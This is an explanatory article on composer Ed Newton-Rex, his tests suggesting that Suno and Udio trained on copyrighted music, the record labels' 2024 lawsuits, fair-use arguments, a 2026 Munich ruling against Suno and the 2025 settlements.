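# Ed Newton-Rex on the record labels' lawsuits and settlements with Suno and Udio

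## Who is Ed Newton-Rex, and why did the record labels sue Suno and Udio?

Ed Newton-Rex is a composer who has spent most of his career building AI systems that make music. He argues that AI companies should get permission before they train on other people's work. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose software turns a written description into a finished song. Newton-Rex had published tests of both services two months earlier, and the results suggested that both companies had trained on copyrighted music. In late 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both companies. Sony is still suing both.

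### From Jukedeck to Fairly Trained

Newton-Rex is a published classical composer. In 2012 he founded Jukedeck, which made music with AI, about a decade before such systems reached a wide audience. TikTok bought Jukedeck in 2019 and he became product director of TikTok's in-house AI lab, according to Engadget's *AI music pioneer quits after disagreement over 'fair use' of copyrighted works*. He later worked at Voicey, which Snap acquired, and in November 2022 he joined Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

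Newton-Rex ran the audio team at Stability AI. In September 2023 the company released Stable Audio, its first commercial product for generating music and sound. Stability had licensed the music used to train the model, and it shared revenue with the rights holders.

He resigned two months later, on 15 November 2023, because he disagreed with the company's general position on copyright, though his own product already had its licences. Stability had told the US Copyright Office, which was studying generative AI, that training on existing content was an "acceptable, transformative and socially beneficial use" (Complete Music Update, 2023). The company was relying on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts judge fair use by four factors, one of which is harm to the market for the original. In a statement that Willison (2023) reprinted, Newton-Rex objected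 that generative models can produce works that compete with the works they trained on. He told the BBC that using creative work without consent was "exploitative" (*AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*).

People then began asking him which companies did license their data, he recalled in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. He said a certificate seemed the easiest and quickest way to answer them. Fairly Trained, the non-profit he set up to issue one, launched in January 2024. It had already certified nine start-ups by then, eight of them in music or audio (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

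Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* sets out the standard, which is short. Every item of training data must fall into one of four categories:

- material that a party with the necessary rights has supplied for training under a contract
- material under a suitable open licence
- material in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer fully owns

The developer must also check the provider's claim to the rights and keep records of what went into each model. The same rules apply to any outside model the developer uses, including one that generates synthetic training data, so a company can't qualify by training on the output of somebody else's unlicensed model.

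The certificate requires consent from the rights holder, meaning whoever owns or controls the copyright. In recorded music, that is often a label rather than the singer. Under the criteria, a licence from an organisation that itself licenses from creators, such as a record label, "is considered consent for these purposes". So a model trained on a label's whole catalogue could earn the certificate even if nobody had asked any of the artists.

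Fairly Trained's home page refers more loosely to "creators' consent" and to creators getting a say, which a reader could easily take to mean the musicians themselves. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* acknowledges that creators disagree about whether a company may license on their behalf and whether a right to opt out is enough, and it leaves both questions open. It argues for starting with rights holders because whoever can refuse can also bargain for pay and credit. A label can bargain this way, but its artists benefit only if their contracts require the label to share the gains or the label chooses to.

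### What Suno and Udio do, and how training copies a recording

Suno and Udio each sell access to a generative music model, an AI system that produces new recordings, often with vocals, from a text prompt or lyrics. A user types something like "a jazz song about New York" and receives two audio files within seconds.

Suno, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a test version in July 2023. By June 2024 it could generate songs up to four minutes long and claimed more than 10 million users. Uncharted Labs, a New York company started by former Google DeepMind researchers, launched Udio in April 2024. Within about two months Udio was reportedly producing ten files a second, or 864,000 a day. Both companies charged for heavier use, up to $24 a month at Suno and $30 at Udio, and Suno let paying users put the results on streaming services such as Spotify.

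Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The labels couldn't see how either company trained its models when they sued, so they inferred the process from how such models generally work. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) against Suno describes four steps. The developer first copies massive numbers of recordings from digital sources. It then removes duplicates and poor audio, and perhaps converts the remaining recordings to a common format. Next it divides the recordings into small units and processes them to set the parameters. Finally, it fine-tunes the model with further processing. The process creates multiple copies, some of them only in computer memory. The labels' claim is about this copying, which happens before the model is finished, even though the finished model consists of numbers rather than song files.

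In October 2026, in its answer to a later suit, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of sound recordings. It also admitted downloading training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free tool, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the music and lyrics, and typically belongs to the songwriters and their publishers. The other covers the sound recording, meaning one particular recorded performance, and typically belongs to a label. Every band that records a cover of "Johnny B. Goode" makes a new recording of the same composition.

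The 2024 suits concern only recordings. Universal owns the copyright in Chuck Berry's recording of "Johnny B. Goode", but, as Suno pointed out in its answer to the court, the composition belongs to BMG Rights Management and Music Services, neither of which is a plaintiff. Udio made the same point about Frank Sinatra's "My Way", according to Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*.

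This matters because US law gives the owner of a recording no claim against someone who independently re-creates the same sounds, however close the imitation. A soundalike may infringe the composition, but that claim belongs to the publisher. The labels therefore alleged that Suno and Udio had infringed by copying their recordings for training, and they offered the songs the services produced as proof of the copying. They did not allege that those songs infringed their recordings, though they reserved the right to do so if the evidence later showed that outputs contained pieces of the originals.

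### The complaints of 24 June 2024

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the US labels' trade body, announced both suits on the day they were filed and called them "RIAA-managed litigation" in *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024). Nine companies from the three major groups sued Suno in the federal court for Massachusetts, and twelve sued Uncharted Labs in the Southern District of New York. The law firm Manatt observed in *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* that such joint action was unusual and that the film and television industries had largely avoided it.

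No artist was a plaintiff, but musicians' organisations backed the suits, and some asked for more than the labels could win with their claims. The president of the American Federation of Musicians, for instance, wanted protections for players that included "consent for the use of their sound, credit, and fair compensation".

The labels sued Suno for direct infringement by reproduction, with one count for recordings made since 1972 and another for older recordings, which a separate federal statute protects. They wanted declarations that Suno and Udio had infringed, injunctions against further infringement, and damages. In the Suno case they sought up to $150,000 per work. They attached a list of recordings, which they said was a sample they meant to expand.

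To show that particular recordings were in the training data, the labels wrote prompts giving a well-known record's decade, genre, subject and singer, and supplied lyrics from the original. They then compared the output with the original, sometimes note by note in side-by-side scores. Suno produced 29 files with similarities to "Johnny B. Goode", one of which matched the rhythm of the chorus and the melodic shape of "go Johnny, go, go". UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) against Udio, filed in New York, describes a file that resembled the Temptations' "My Girl" in melody, chords and backing vocals. Another file had a line with a melody identical to Green Day's "American Idiot", and twelve more contained portions of Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". For one of those twelve, the labels had typed the singer's name with a space between every letter.

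Supplying a song's lyrics does not give the model its melody, so a near-identical melody almost certainly came from the training data. However, it could have come from a cover version rather than the plaintiffs' recording, since both have the same melody. In the Suno complaint, the labels also did not say how many attempts produced nothing recognisable, and they claimed only that the test "sometimes" reveals what a model trained on.

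The producer tags are better evidence on this point. A producer tag is a short, distinctive sound that a producer or artist puts in a recording as a signature. One Suno file opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt had not mentioned him. Another repeated Jason Derulo's name at the start, much as Derulo sings it on his own records. A cover band would have little reason to reproduce either. However, a tag that appears on many tracks points to a producer's work in general rather than to a particular recording.

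The labels also cited Antonio Rodriguez, an early Suno investor, who had told *Rolling Stone* that he probably would not have invested if the company had had deals with labels at the start. Udio's chief executive, David Ding, had described training on "publicly-available" music from the internet, and the labels responded that publicly available does not mean public domain. When the labels wrote to the two companies before suing, neither denied the copying. Both said their training data was confidential and invoked fair use. Against Udio, the labels also quoted outside observers, including Newton-Rex, from his April 2024 article on the service.

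Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, replied that the technology was built to generate "completely new outputs" and did not let users reference specific artists, according to AP's *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement* (2024). But some of the labels' prompts to Suno had included "jerry lee lewis" and "disco abba pop". Udio did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ciplawyer.cn's *Music labels sue AI companies Suno, Udio for US copyright infringement* (2024).

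### Who has settled

Sony has settled with neither company. By May 2026, Universal's labels and Sony were the only plaintiffs left in the Suno case, according to the caption of UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026). On 30 October 2026, that case was still awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Suno asked the court that day to pause a second suit, over more than 60,000 further recordings, until the ruling came, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). At $150,000 each, damages for those recordings alone could theoretically reach about $9 billion.

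Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. Moon's *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (2026) reports that Sony filed another suit in July 2026. In the original case, a judge has given Udio until 18 December 2026 to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

Suno has found other partners since, among them BMG and the distributor Believe, which worked with it on the v6 models of September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Neither was a plaintiff in the 2024 suits, so those deals ended none of the litigation. The latest reports, from 30 October 2026 for Suno and 5 December 2026 for Udio, show no major-label settlement beyond the three of late 2025:

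- 29 October 2025: Universal and Udio
- 19 November 2025: Warner and Udio
- 25 November 2025: Warner and Suno

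## What did his tests of Suno and Udio show, and what did he argue from them?

In April 2024 Newton-Rex published two analyses in *Music Business Worldwide*, a news site for the music trade. He showed that Suno and Udio could produce songs that closely resembled famous ones, and he thought the resemblance was very unlikely to be a coincidence in Suno's case. Suno has since admitted in court that it trained on nearly all the music it could find online. US courts have yet to decide whether he is also right that the law forbids such training without permission. A Munich court ruled against Suno in July 2026, but for a narrower reason than his.

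### The two analyses

Neither company would disclose its training data, so Newton-Rex looked for traces of it in the songs the services produced, beginning with version 3 of Suno. To test melodies, he pasted in the full lyrics of an existing song, named a broad style such as "britpop" and let Suno write the music. He then transposed the results to a common key so he could compare Suno's tune with the original. He never generated many songs from one prompt, and most of his examples were among the first two songs produced.

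In one test he entered the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" and asked for 1980s dance-pop. Suno set them to nearly the same chords as a different hit, Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive". In C minor, the two sequences are:

- **"I Will Survive":** Cm – Fm – B♭ – E♭ – A♭ – D half-diminished – Gsus – G
- **Suno's song:** Cm – Fm – B♭ – E♭ – A♭ – Fm – G – G

Six of the eight chords are identical. The sixth chord differs, but all three notes of Suno's F minor (F, A♭ and C) also belong to the D half-diminished chord in Gaynor's song. The seventh differs because Gaynor's song briefly holds one note of the G chord too high ("sus" is short for "suspended"), while Suno goes straight to the plain chord. Newton-Rex thought these substitutions had little effect on how the sequence sounds.

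Gaynor's chords, which he called distinctive, follow a common pattern. Up to the G, the root of each chord is a fifth below the previous one, and "Fly Me to the Moon", written in 1954, opens with the same series. Suno's model could have learned the pattern from many other songs.

The melodies are better evidence. When given the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" and the style "70s british rock", Suno reproduced the "Galileo" line almost exactly, at similar pitches and in a similar register. When given the lyrics of "Tracks of My Tears", it produced a song that began with the same five pitches as the Smokey Robinson and the Miracles version.

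Another example came from a Suno user who wished to remain anonymous. The user asked for an instrumental in the style of Chicago drill, a kind of rap, and entered no lyrics. Near the start of the track, a voice says "It's Yung Slim". Yung Slim is a real artist, and the track has the same bass line as his song "Dead One".

Udio launched soon after the Suno article appeared, and Newton-Rex reported similar results in *Yes… Udio’s output resembles copyrighted music, too*. When he entered words close to those of ABBA's "Dancing Queen", Udio sang "we can jive" to the same basic melody as ABBA's "you can jive", with almost the same rhythm and backing harmony.

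He also tried Udio's default setting, in which the service writes the lyrics itself. He asked it to start with the opening of a famous song by a particular band and continue in a new way. Udio returned songs containing words from Coldplay's "Yellow" and the Beatles' "Yesterday", though he had entered neither song's lyrics. He produced four songs with words from "Yellow".

This shows that a model somewhere in Udio's product had learned copyrighted lyrics. But Newton-Rex didn't know whether Udio wrote its lyrics with its own model or another company's (Suno used OpenAI's), and a language model can learn the words of "Yellow" from a web page. So the borrowed lyrics are weak evidence of which recordings Udio's music model was trained on.

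### Chance, licensed training or unlicensed training

Newton-Rex saw three possible explanations for the resemblances: chance, Suno training on copyrighted music with licences, or Suno training on it without them. He found it hard to believe that melodies like "Galileo" would turn up by chance within the first couple of attempts, particularly alongside all the other similarities. But he wrote that it was impossible to say categorically what Suno had trained on.

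The songs could not show whether Suno had licences, since a licensed model would produce the same resemblances. Newton-Rex relied instead on the early investor's remark about the lack of label deals, and on a statement by *Billboard*'s editors that Suno had no agreement with the three major label groups or the US music publishers' association. He had less evidence about Udio. He pointed out that the company was founded only in December 2023, which left about four months to negotiate licences before its launch, but he did not conclude whether it had any.

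His argument that the resemblances were not chance also has gaps. He did not report how many prompts he tried or how many of the outputs resembled no particular song. He generated only a few songs per prompt, so he could not pick the best of hundreds, but he could still choose which prompts to publish. He also accepted many kinds of match, including melodies, chords, rhythms, bass lines, drumbeats and voices. A match with any famous song could count, as when he aimed for Rick Astley and found a resemblance to Gloria Gaynor. Some of the matches are very short. In "The Winner Takes It All", for example, only the first three notes agree, and many unrelated melodies share three notes.

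He lacked a base rate, meaning how often such matches appear when a model was not trained on the original. One could estimate it by giving the same lyrics to a model known to have trained only on other music, or to human songwriters, and counting the matches.

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, later ran a similar test for its own suit against Suno. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026), GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style for six well-known songs, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered 338 prompts into versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit.

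GEMA gave the court the clearest output for each song and said that other outputs also infringed, so these counts don't measure how often the method works. Suno did not dispute that all six songs were in its training data. The test therefore shows that this method can get a model to reproduce songs it was trained on, but it includes no comparison with songs the model was not trained on.

Suno argued in Munich that the lyrics explained the similarities, because syllables and stresses shape the rhythm and contour of a tune. The court disagreed, reasoning that words may influence where the stresses fall, but a composer can set the same words to entirely different notes, chords and tempos. It also ruled out chance, which Suno had not offered as an explanation, because the matching passages were so long and complex.

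The court's reasoning supports Newton-Rex's matches in pitch, such as "Galileo", more than his matches in rhythm. One of his examples from Oasis's "Don't Look Back in Anger" matched only in rhythm, and the words could account for some of the similarity.

Lyrics can also cue the model to reproduce a tune it has already learned. The Munich Regional Court I cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno nonsense words that imitated the sounds and rhymes of real lyrics. Suno often responded with music close to the original song. This works only if the model learned the tune in training, so entering lyrics is a reasonable way to detect training data, but a poor guide to what Suno produces when users enter their own words.

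When discussing voices that sounded like famous singers, Newton-Rex also suggested that the dataset might be full of good soundalikes, though he left this out of his list of three possibilities. A model trained on cover versions could have produced "Galileo" without training on Queen's recording, although it would still have learned from a copyrighted composition. The spoken "It's Yung Slim" is harder to explain this way. His tests made it likely that Suno had trained on copyrighted music, but they could not show which recordings it had used or whether anyone had given permission.

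### What the companies later admitted

The labels used much the same method as Newton-Rex when they sued in June 2024. He had said only that the similarities were very unlikely to be due to chance, but the labels said that such close similarity would be impossible if Suno had not trained on their recordings, 404 Media reported.

Little of what he said that summer appears in the press. ABA Journal's *Record labels sue two startups for training AI models on their songs* paraphrases one remark, that he found it easy to use both services to make songs that sounded like Queen, ABBA, Oasis, Blink-182 and Ed Sheeran. SiliconANGLE (2024) cited his April tests in its report on the suits.

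Both companies answered the labels' lawsuits on 1 August 2024. Suno wrote that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, amounting to tens of millions of recordings, according to 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on ‘Essentially All Music’*. Suno said these presumably included the labels' recordings, and that the case was "not a 'whodunnit'". The RIAA called this a major concession. Press reports on the answers quoted the RIAA but apparently included no new comment from Newton-Rex.

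In its first answer, Suno did not name its sources and said it had respected paywalls and password protections. In its answer to the labels' amended complaint, filed on 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) admitted that it had obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP. It had already told the labels this privately in May 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training* reported that Udio made the same admission in April 2026, in its answer to Sony.

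These admissions confirm Newton-Rex's suspicion that Suno had trained on copyrighted music without the labels' permission, but they don't confirm each of his examples. Suno admits to training on tens of millions of recordings but still denies that similar outputs prove it trained on a particular one.

The labels no longer depend on inferring from the outputs what was in the training data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, they compared the training data with their catalogues using audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from its sound, and say they found 61,026 of their works.

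### His argument against fair use

Newton-Rex did not claim that the songs he generated were themselves infringements. He used them as clues to the training data, and his legal argument concerns the training. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a model involves copying the works it learns from.
2. Copying them without a licence infringes copyright, whether or not the model ever produces anything similar.
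3. When US courts decide whether fair use excuses copying, they consider how it affects the market for the original.
4. AI songs compete with the songs the model learned from, because people who listen to one are not listening to the other.

Newton-Rex concluded from this that it was hard to see how training on copyrighted music could be fair use. The second step isn't enough to support that conclusion, since it holds only if fair use does not apply, which is the point in dispute. His argument therefore depends mostly on competition.

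In 2024, Newton-Rex had little evidence that AI music was competing with musicians' work. He reported that some people were already listening to Suno instead of Spotify. In the Udio article, he also quoted an open letter in which more than 200 artists and songwriters warned that AI music would "substantially dilute the royalty pools". They were concerned that, because streaming services divide a pool of money among the tracks people play, an AI song can reduce a musician's income without resembling any of that musician's work. This concern is plausible, but he had no figures for how much listening had moved to AI music.

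The argument also faces a legal difficulty, because two federal judges in California disagreed in June 2025 about whether ordinary competition of this kind counts as harm under fair use. Both were hearing suits that authors had brought over language models. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that a flood of competing AI works could count, though the authors lost because they had not produced the evidence. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup rejected that view and compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write creates more competing writers. Newton-Rex's fourth step holds only if a court agrees with Chhabria, and a label would still have to prove the harm.

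Suno and Udio reply that training is transformative, meaning that it uses the recordings for a new purpose. Suno's chief executive took that position when the labels sued, according to Manatt. In its 2026 answer, Suno described the copying as a technical process that the public never sees and that leads to a new, non-infringing product, and called this "quintessential fair use". Udio used the same phrase in its answer to Sony. Both judges in the California cases had found training highly transformative, and Suno relied on their findings in Munich.

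The reply is stronger against the labels than it would be against songwriters, because the owner of a recording has no claim against a soundalike. But an output with Queen's melody could infringe the composition, in which case the product would infringe after all. According to ABA Journal, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, told Bloomberg in 2024 that AI companies had plausible fair use defences, but that courts might treat music differently from text, images or code.

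### The Munich ruling and the US cases

GEMA's suit concerned compositions, so it could challenge the outputs directly. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I found that Suno's models had memorised the six works, though only the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno could reproduce the songs recognisably from the models' parameters, even though the models did not contain them as audio files. Suno objected that its parameters had too little room for even 1% of the training data. The court called this irrelevant, because GEMA needed to show only that the models had memorised these six works.

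Suno had trained the models in the United States, so the court applied US law to the training and worked through the four fair use factors itself. It found all four against Suno, as SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) sets out:

- **Purpose of the use:** Suno had produced close copies of the songs and so had not transformed them. It had also bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading, which the court treated as a sign of bad faith.
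- **Nature of the works:** the outputs drew on the creative parts of the songs.
- **Amount used:** the copied music did not stay inside a technical process, because it reached the public through the outputs.
- **Effect on the market:** the outputs could replace the originals, and the court mentioned YouTube tutorials on making covers of famous songs with Suno.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works in these ways and to tell GEMA what it had earned from some of them. It also found Suno liable for damages, in an amount still to be determined.

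GEMA treated the ruling as broad support for licensing, saying in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that the court had confirmed that AI companies need licences under US law too. The decision is narrower. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to fairly simple prompts.

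The Munich court treated resemblance as decisive, although Newton-Rex had argued that it was unnecessary. The judges also accepted that a German exception for text and data mining can cover the copying needed to prepare training data, but not the copies that remain in a finished model. The ruling therefore supports his argument much less when Suno trained on a song but cannot reproduce it. The first-instance decision was not yet final when SKW Schwarz wrote about it in August, and US courts do not have to follow a German court's reading of US law.

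As of the latest reports, no US court had ruled on fair use in the Suno or Udio cases, but judges in both have let the labels pursue a separate claim that the companies illegally circumvented YouTube's protections. In New York, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony's claim against Udio proceed on 15 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). In Massachusetts, Judge Dennis Saylor refused to let Universal and Sony add the 61,026 recordings to their case against Suno, but left them free to ask again. He allowed them to add a circumvention claim on 18 August, Music Business Worldwide reported.

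Suno argues that the statute forbids bypassing controls on access to a work, and that YouTube's system only controls copying. The labels seek up to $2,500 per act of circumvention. Fair use is a defence to the copying but not to the circumvention, so Suno could win on fair use and still owe damages.

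## Why did he call the 2025 settlements wins for musicians?

Newton-Rex called the settlements wins because Suno and Udio had trained on music without permission and now agreed to move to licensed models. He also praised Universal's deal with Udio for paying for training, asking artists to opt in and keeping AI songs off streaming services. When Universal and Udio announced the deal, they confirmed the licensing and the restriction on where songs could go, but they did not promise to pay artists for training. AI songs still reach streaming services despite that restriction, partly because Suno's paying users can still download theirs.

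### What he praised in the Universal–Udio deal

Newton-Rex made his case in *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, an op-ed for Music Business Worldwide. He wrote it within a day of the announcement and warned that details were scarce. (He also dated the labels' suits to August 2024, but the labels had sued that June.)

He thought the most important point was that Udio "in its current form will all but cease to exist". In their announcement (Universal Music Group, 2025), the companies planned a new subscription service for 2026, where people could customise, stream and share songs using AI trained on "authorized and licensed music". Until then the existing service would stay open, with extra filtering and fingerprinting. So Udio could keep running its old models for months, and the companies did not say whether it would delete them afterwards.

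In the op-ed, Newton-Rex also stated as fact that artists and songwriters would earn money when Udio trained on their music, and not only when a user built a new song on it. He got the detail about training from *Billboard*, as he acknowledged that morning in a post on X, archived by the analytics site LunarCrush. Universal and Udio announced only a "compensatory" settlement, plus licences for recordings and compositions that would bring "further revenue opportunities" for artists and songwriters. They did not disclose the sums or explain how they would share the money.

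He took the deal as proof that AI companies can pay for training, which people in the industry had told him was unrealistic. He is right, and his own Stable Audio had already shown it in 2023. His stronger claim, that training "must be paid for", does not follow. Complete Music Update's *Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal* attributed the wave of deals to the risk of enormous damages while the law was unsettled. A company with a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in court could sensibly pay up to about $100 million to avoid the trial, even though it would probably win.

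He called the artists' opt-in "crucial", again relying on *Billboard*. Universal and Udio left it out of their joint announcement, but Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, wrote in a blog post that artists would be able to give permission for how their music was used, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit* (2025). That could mean permission to train on a song, or only permission for fans to remix it.

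The companies were clearest that Udio would become a walled garden, meaning people could play and share its AI-generated songs only within the service. Udio turned off downloads immediately. Newton-Rex expected this to stop Udio's songs from competing unfairly with musicians on other services. It would also make AI songs less likely to appear in the playlists of people who, like him, did not want to hear them.

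### Bartz v. Anthropic and the case for suing

Newton-Rex also argued that the settlement showed the value of going to court. AI enthusiasts had called the lawsuits a waste of time and told musicians to "adapt or die". That same week the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group that represents Suno among others, had asked President Trump to have the Justice Department intervene on AI companies' side in copyright suits. On X, Newton-Rex took the request as a sign that the companies expected to lose.

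His second example was Bartz v. Anthropic, the authors' suit that Anthropic had just settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement supports his view that suing can win money, but it does not show that AI companies must pay for training. *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*, in Music Business Worldwide, noted that Judge Alsup had already ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its downloading of books from pirate libraries was not. The authors' leverage therefore came from how Anthropic had obtained the books. Newton-Rex left the ruling out of his op-ed. A few days later, he acknowledged on X that the fair use decision had favored the AI companies, and pointed out that the judge in the Meta case had disagreed with it.

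Udio faced a similar claim when it settled. In September 2025, after the Bartz ruling, the labels had accused it of illegally ripping its training data from YouTube. Udio asked the court to dismiss that claim on 10 October, the labels replied on 24 October, and Universal announced its settlement five days later. Neither company has said how much the YouTube claim contributed to the deal, so outsiders can't assume the settlement was only for training.

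Other rights holders had mixed results in court that autumn. On 4 November a British judge rejected Getty Images' argument that Stability AI's image model was an infringing copy of its training data. Newton-Rex called the ruling "very disappointing". A week later he celebrated a German ruling that OpenAI had infringed copyright by training on song lyrics.

A settlement also keeps a court from deciding whether unlicensed training is legal, the question Newton-Rex most wants answered. He seems to have shared this concern. In January 2026, writing about a suit against the chipmaker Nvidia over pirated books, he said he expected another billion-dollar settlement but hoped the plaintiffs in one of these cases would refuse to settle and "push it all the way".

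### Warner's deals, and the downloads that Suno kept

Warner settled with Udio on 19 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025), the deal covered recordings and publishing, and Udio would again train its new models on licensed music. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* reported that the deal restricted downloads much as Universal's had.

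Six days later Warner settled with Suno and let it keep offering downloads. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*, Suno would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. Free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them. Paying users would get a monthly allowance of downloads and could buy more.

| Deal | New models | Downloads |
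|---|---|---|
| Universal–Udio | Trained on licensed music, due in 2026 | None |
| Warner–Udio | Trained on licensed music, due in 2026 | Restrictions similar to Universal's |
| Warner–Suno | Licensed models, due in 2026 | Paying users only, with monthly caps and the option to buy more |

Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno*.

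Newton-Rex called the announcement "a very good day for musicians" because Suno would move to licensed models and retire the old ones, but he said more details were needed. *Democratization vs. Copyright*, a Substack newsletter by dancingteeth, a former employee of the AI music company Mubert, quotes him calling it a "huge win" on LinkedIn. The newsletter paraphrases him as arguing that Suno had admitted training on copyrighted music and was now agreeing to pay, and that this proved scraping could be stopped.

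Reports of his reaction include no comment on the downloads. That is surprising, because a month earlier he had called it "hugely important" that Udio's songs could not leave the platform. On 14 November he had also urged people to quit Spotify because it refused to act on AI music. By the standard of his op-ed, Warner had won licensing from Suno but given up most of the limits on songs leaving the platform.

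Suno did replace its models in September 2026. Universal and Sony responded with a new suit, alleging that Suno had found a roundabout way to train the new models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

### Does confinement protect musicians?

Every play of an AI song on a streaming service takes a little from the royalty pool that musicians share. To show the scale of the problem, Newton-Rex cited a report by Deezer, a French streaming service, that 28% of the songs it received each day were AI-generated. Two weeks later he posted a new figure of 34%. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that by October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

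But an uploaded AI song takes money from musicians only if it gets played. On Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning somebody faked the plays, usually with bots, to collect royalties. At that rate, real listening to AI songs would be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all Deezer streams.

If a service pays out $100 million and AI songs get 1–3% of the plays, they would receive $1–3 million, or much less if the service refused to pay for fake plays. Musicians would still lose money, but far less than readers might expect from a figure of 28% or 50%.

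Deezer may not be typical, because it labels AI songs and keeps them out of its recommendations. Listeners on other services may hear more of them, and Newton-Rex pointed out in November 2025 that AI music had topped Spotify's charts. Deezer's policy is also another way to spare listeners music they don't want, whichever AI company made it.

The AI share of Deezer's uploads kept rising after Udio stopped downloads, going from about a quarter to over half on peak days in the following year. It might have risen faster if Udio had stayed open, but anyone who wanted to put AI songs on streaming services could switch to Suno.

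Keeping Udio's songs on its platform also doesn't stop them from competing for listeners' time, which was central to Newton-Rex's argument against fair use. Somebody who spends the evening on Udio isn't listening to musicians' own recordings. That listening no longer takes money from Spotify's royalty pool, but the listener might cancel Spotify altogether. Musicians would then need Udio's licence payments to make up the loss, and the size of those payments is secret.

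### Open studios or walled gardens

In February 2026, Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, who had spent nearly two decades at Warner, made the company's case against confining music to closed systems in a LinkedIn post called "Open Studios, not walled gardens". He argued that if the industry had done this over the past 25 years, streaming as we know it would not exist, billions of people would not be using music legally on platforms for user-generated content, and bedroom producers would not be making hits.

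Streaming is an odd example for him to choose, since Spotify subscribers can't take songs out of the app and republish them. His point about users' own content is stronger. Someone who has worked on a song for weeks will usually want to release it, and a walled garden stops that person as well as the spammer who uploads thousands.

Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, had defended walled gardens on a *Billboard* podcast the week before. He wanted fans to play with an artist's music inside a service, but not to post the results on Spotify or Apple Music, where they would "compete with the artist". He also hinted that this was a main reason Universal had not settled with Suno. His argument is most convincing for remixes and songs that use an artist's voice, and less convincing for a song that doesn't draw on any particular artist, which competes with an artist much as any other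 new release does.

Several artists' representatives, including the heads of the Music Artist Coalition and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, also opposed Suno's approach. *Say No to Suno*, their open letter of 23 February 2026, urged the music community to reject Suno. Like the artists who signed the 2024 open letter, they warned that AI songs dilute royalty pools, according to Waworuntu (2026) in *Industry figures address AI-generated music in Say No to Suno open letter*.

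Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, suggested that Warner let Suno stay open because it feared losing the market to unregulated foreign competitors. After the deal, dancingteeth reported, some Suno users asked the Chinese company Alibaba to release a free music model. If many of them switched to an unlicensed service, musicians would not be paid, and the songs generated there would not be confined to the service.

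Suno has since tightened its rules. In August 2026 it announced its download caps, along with watermarks and fingerprinting to make its songs traceable, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal*. Users can pay for extra downloads, so the caps should deter people who upload thousands of songs that earn pennies each, but not anyone whose songs earn more than the fee.

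Artists can also get some Suno songs onto streaming services through the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore. Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* reported that the two companies had blocked Suno's songs in April 2026 but agreed to carry those that artists make with the new models.

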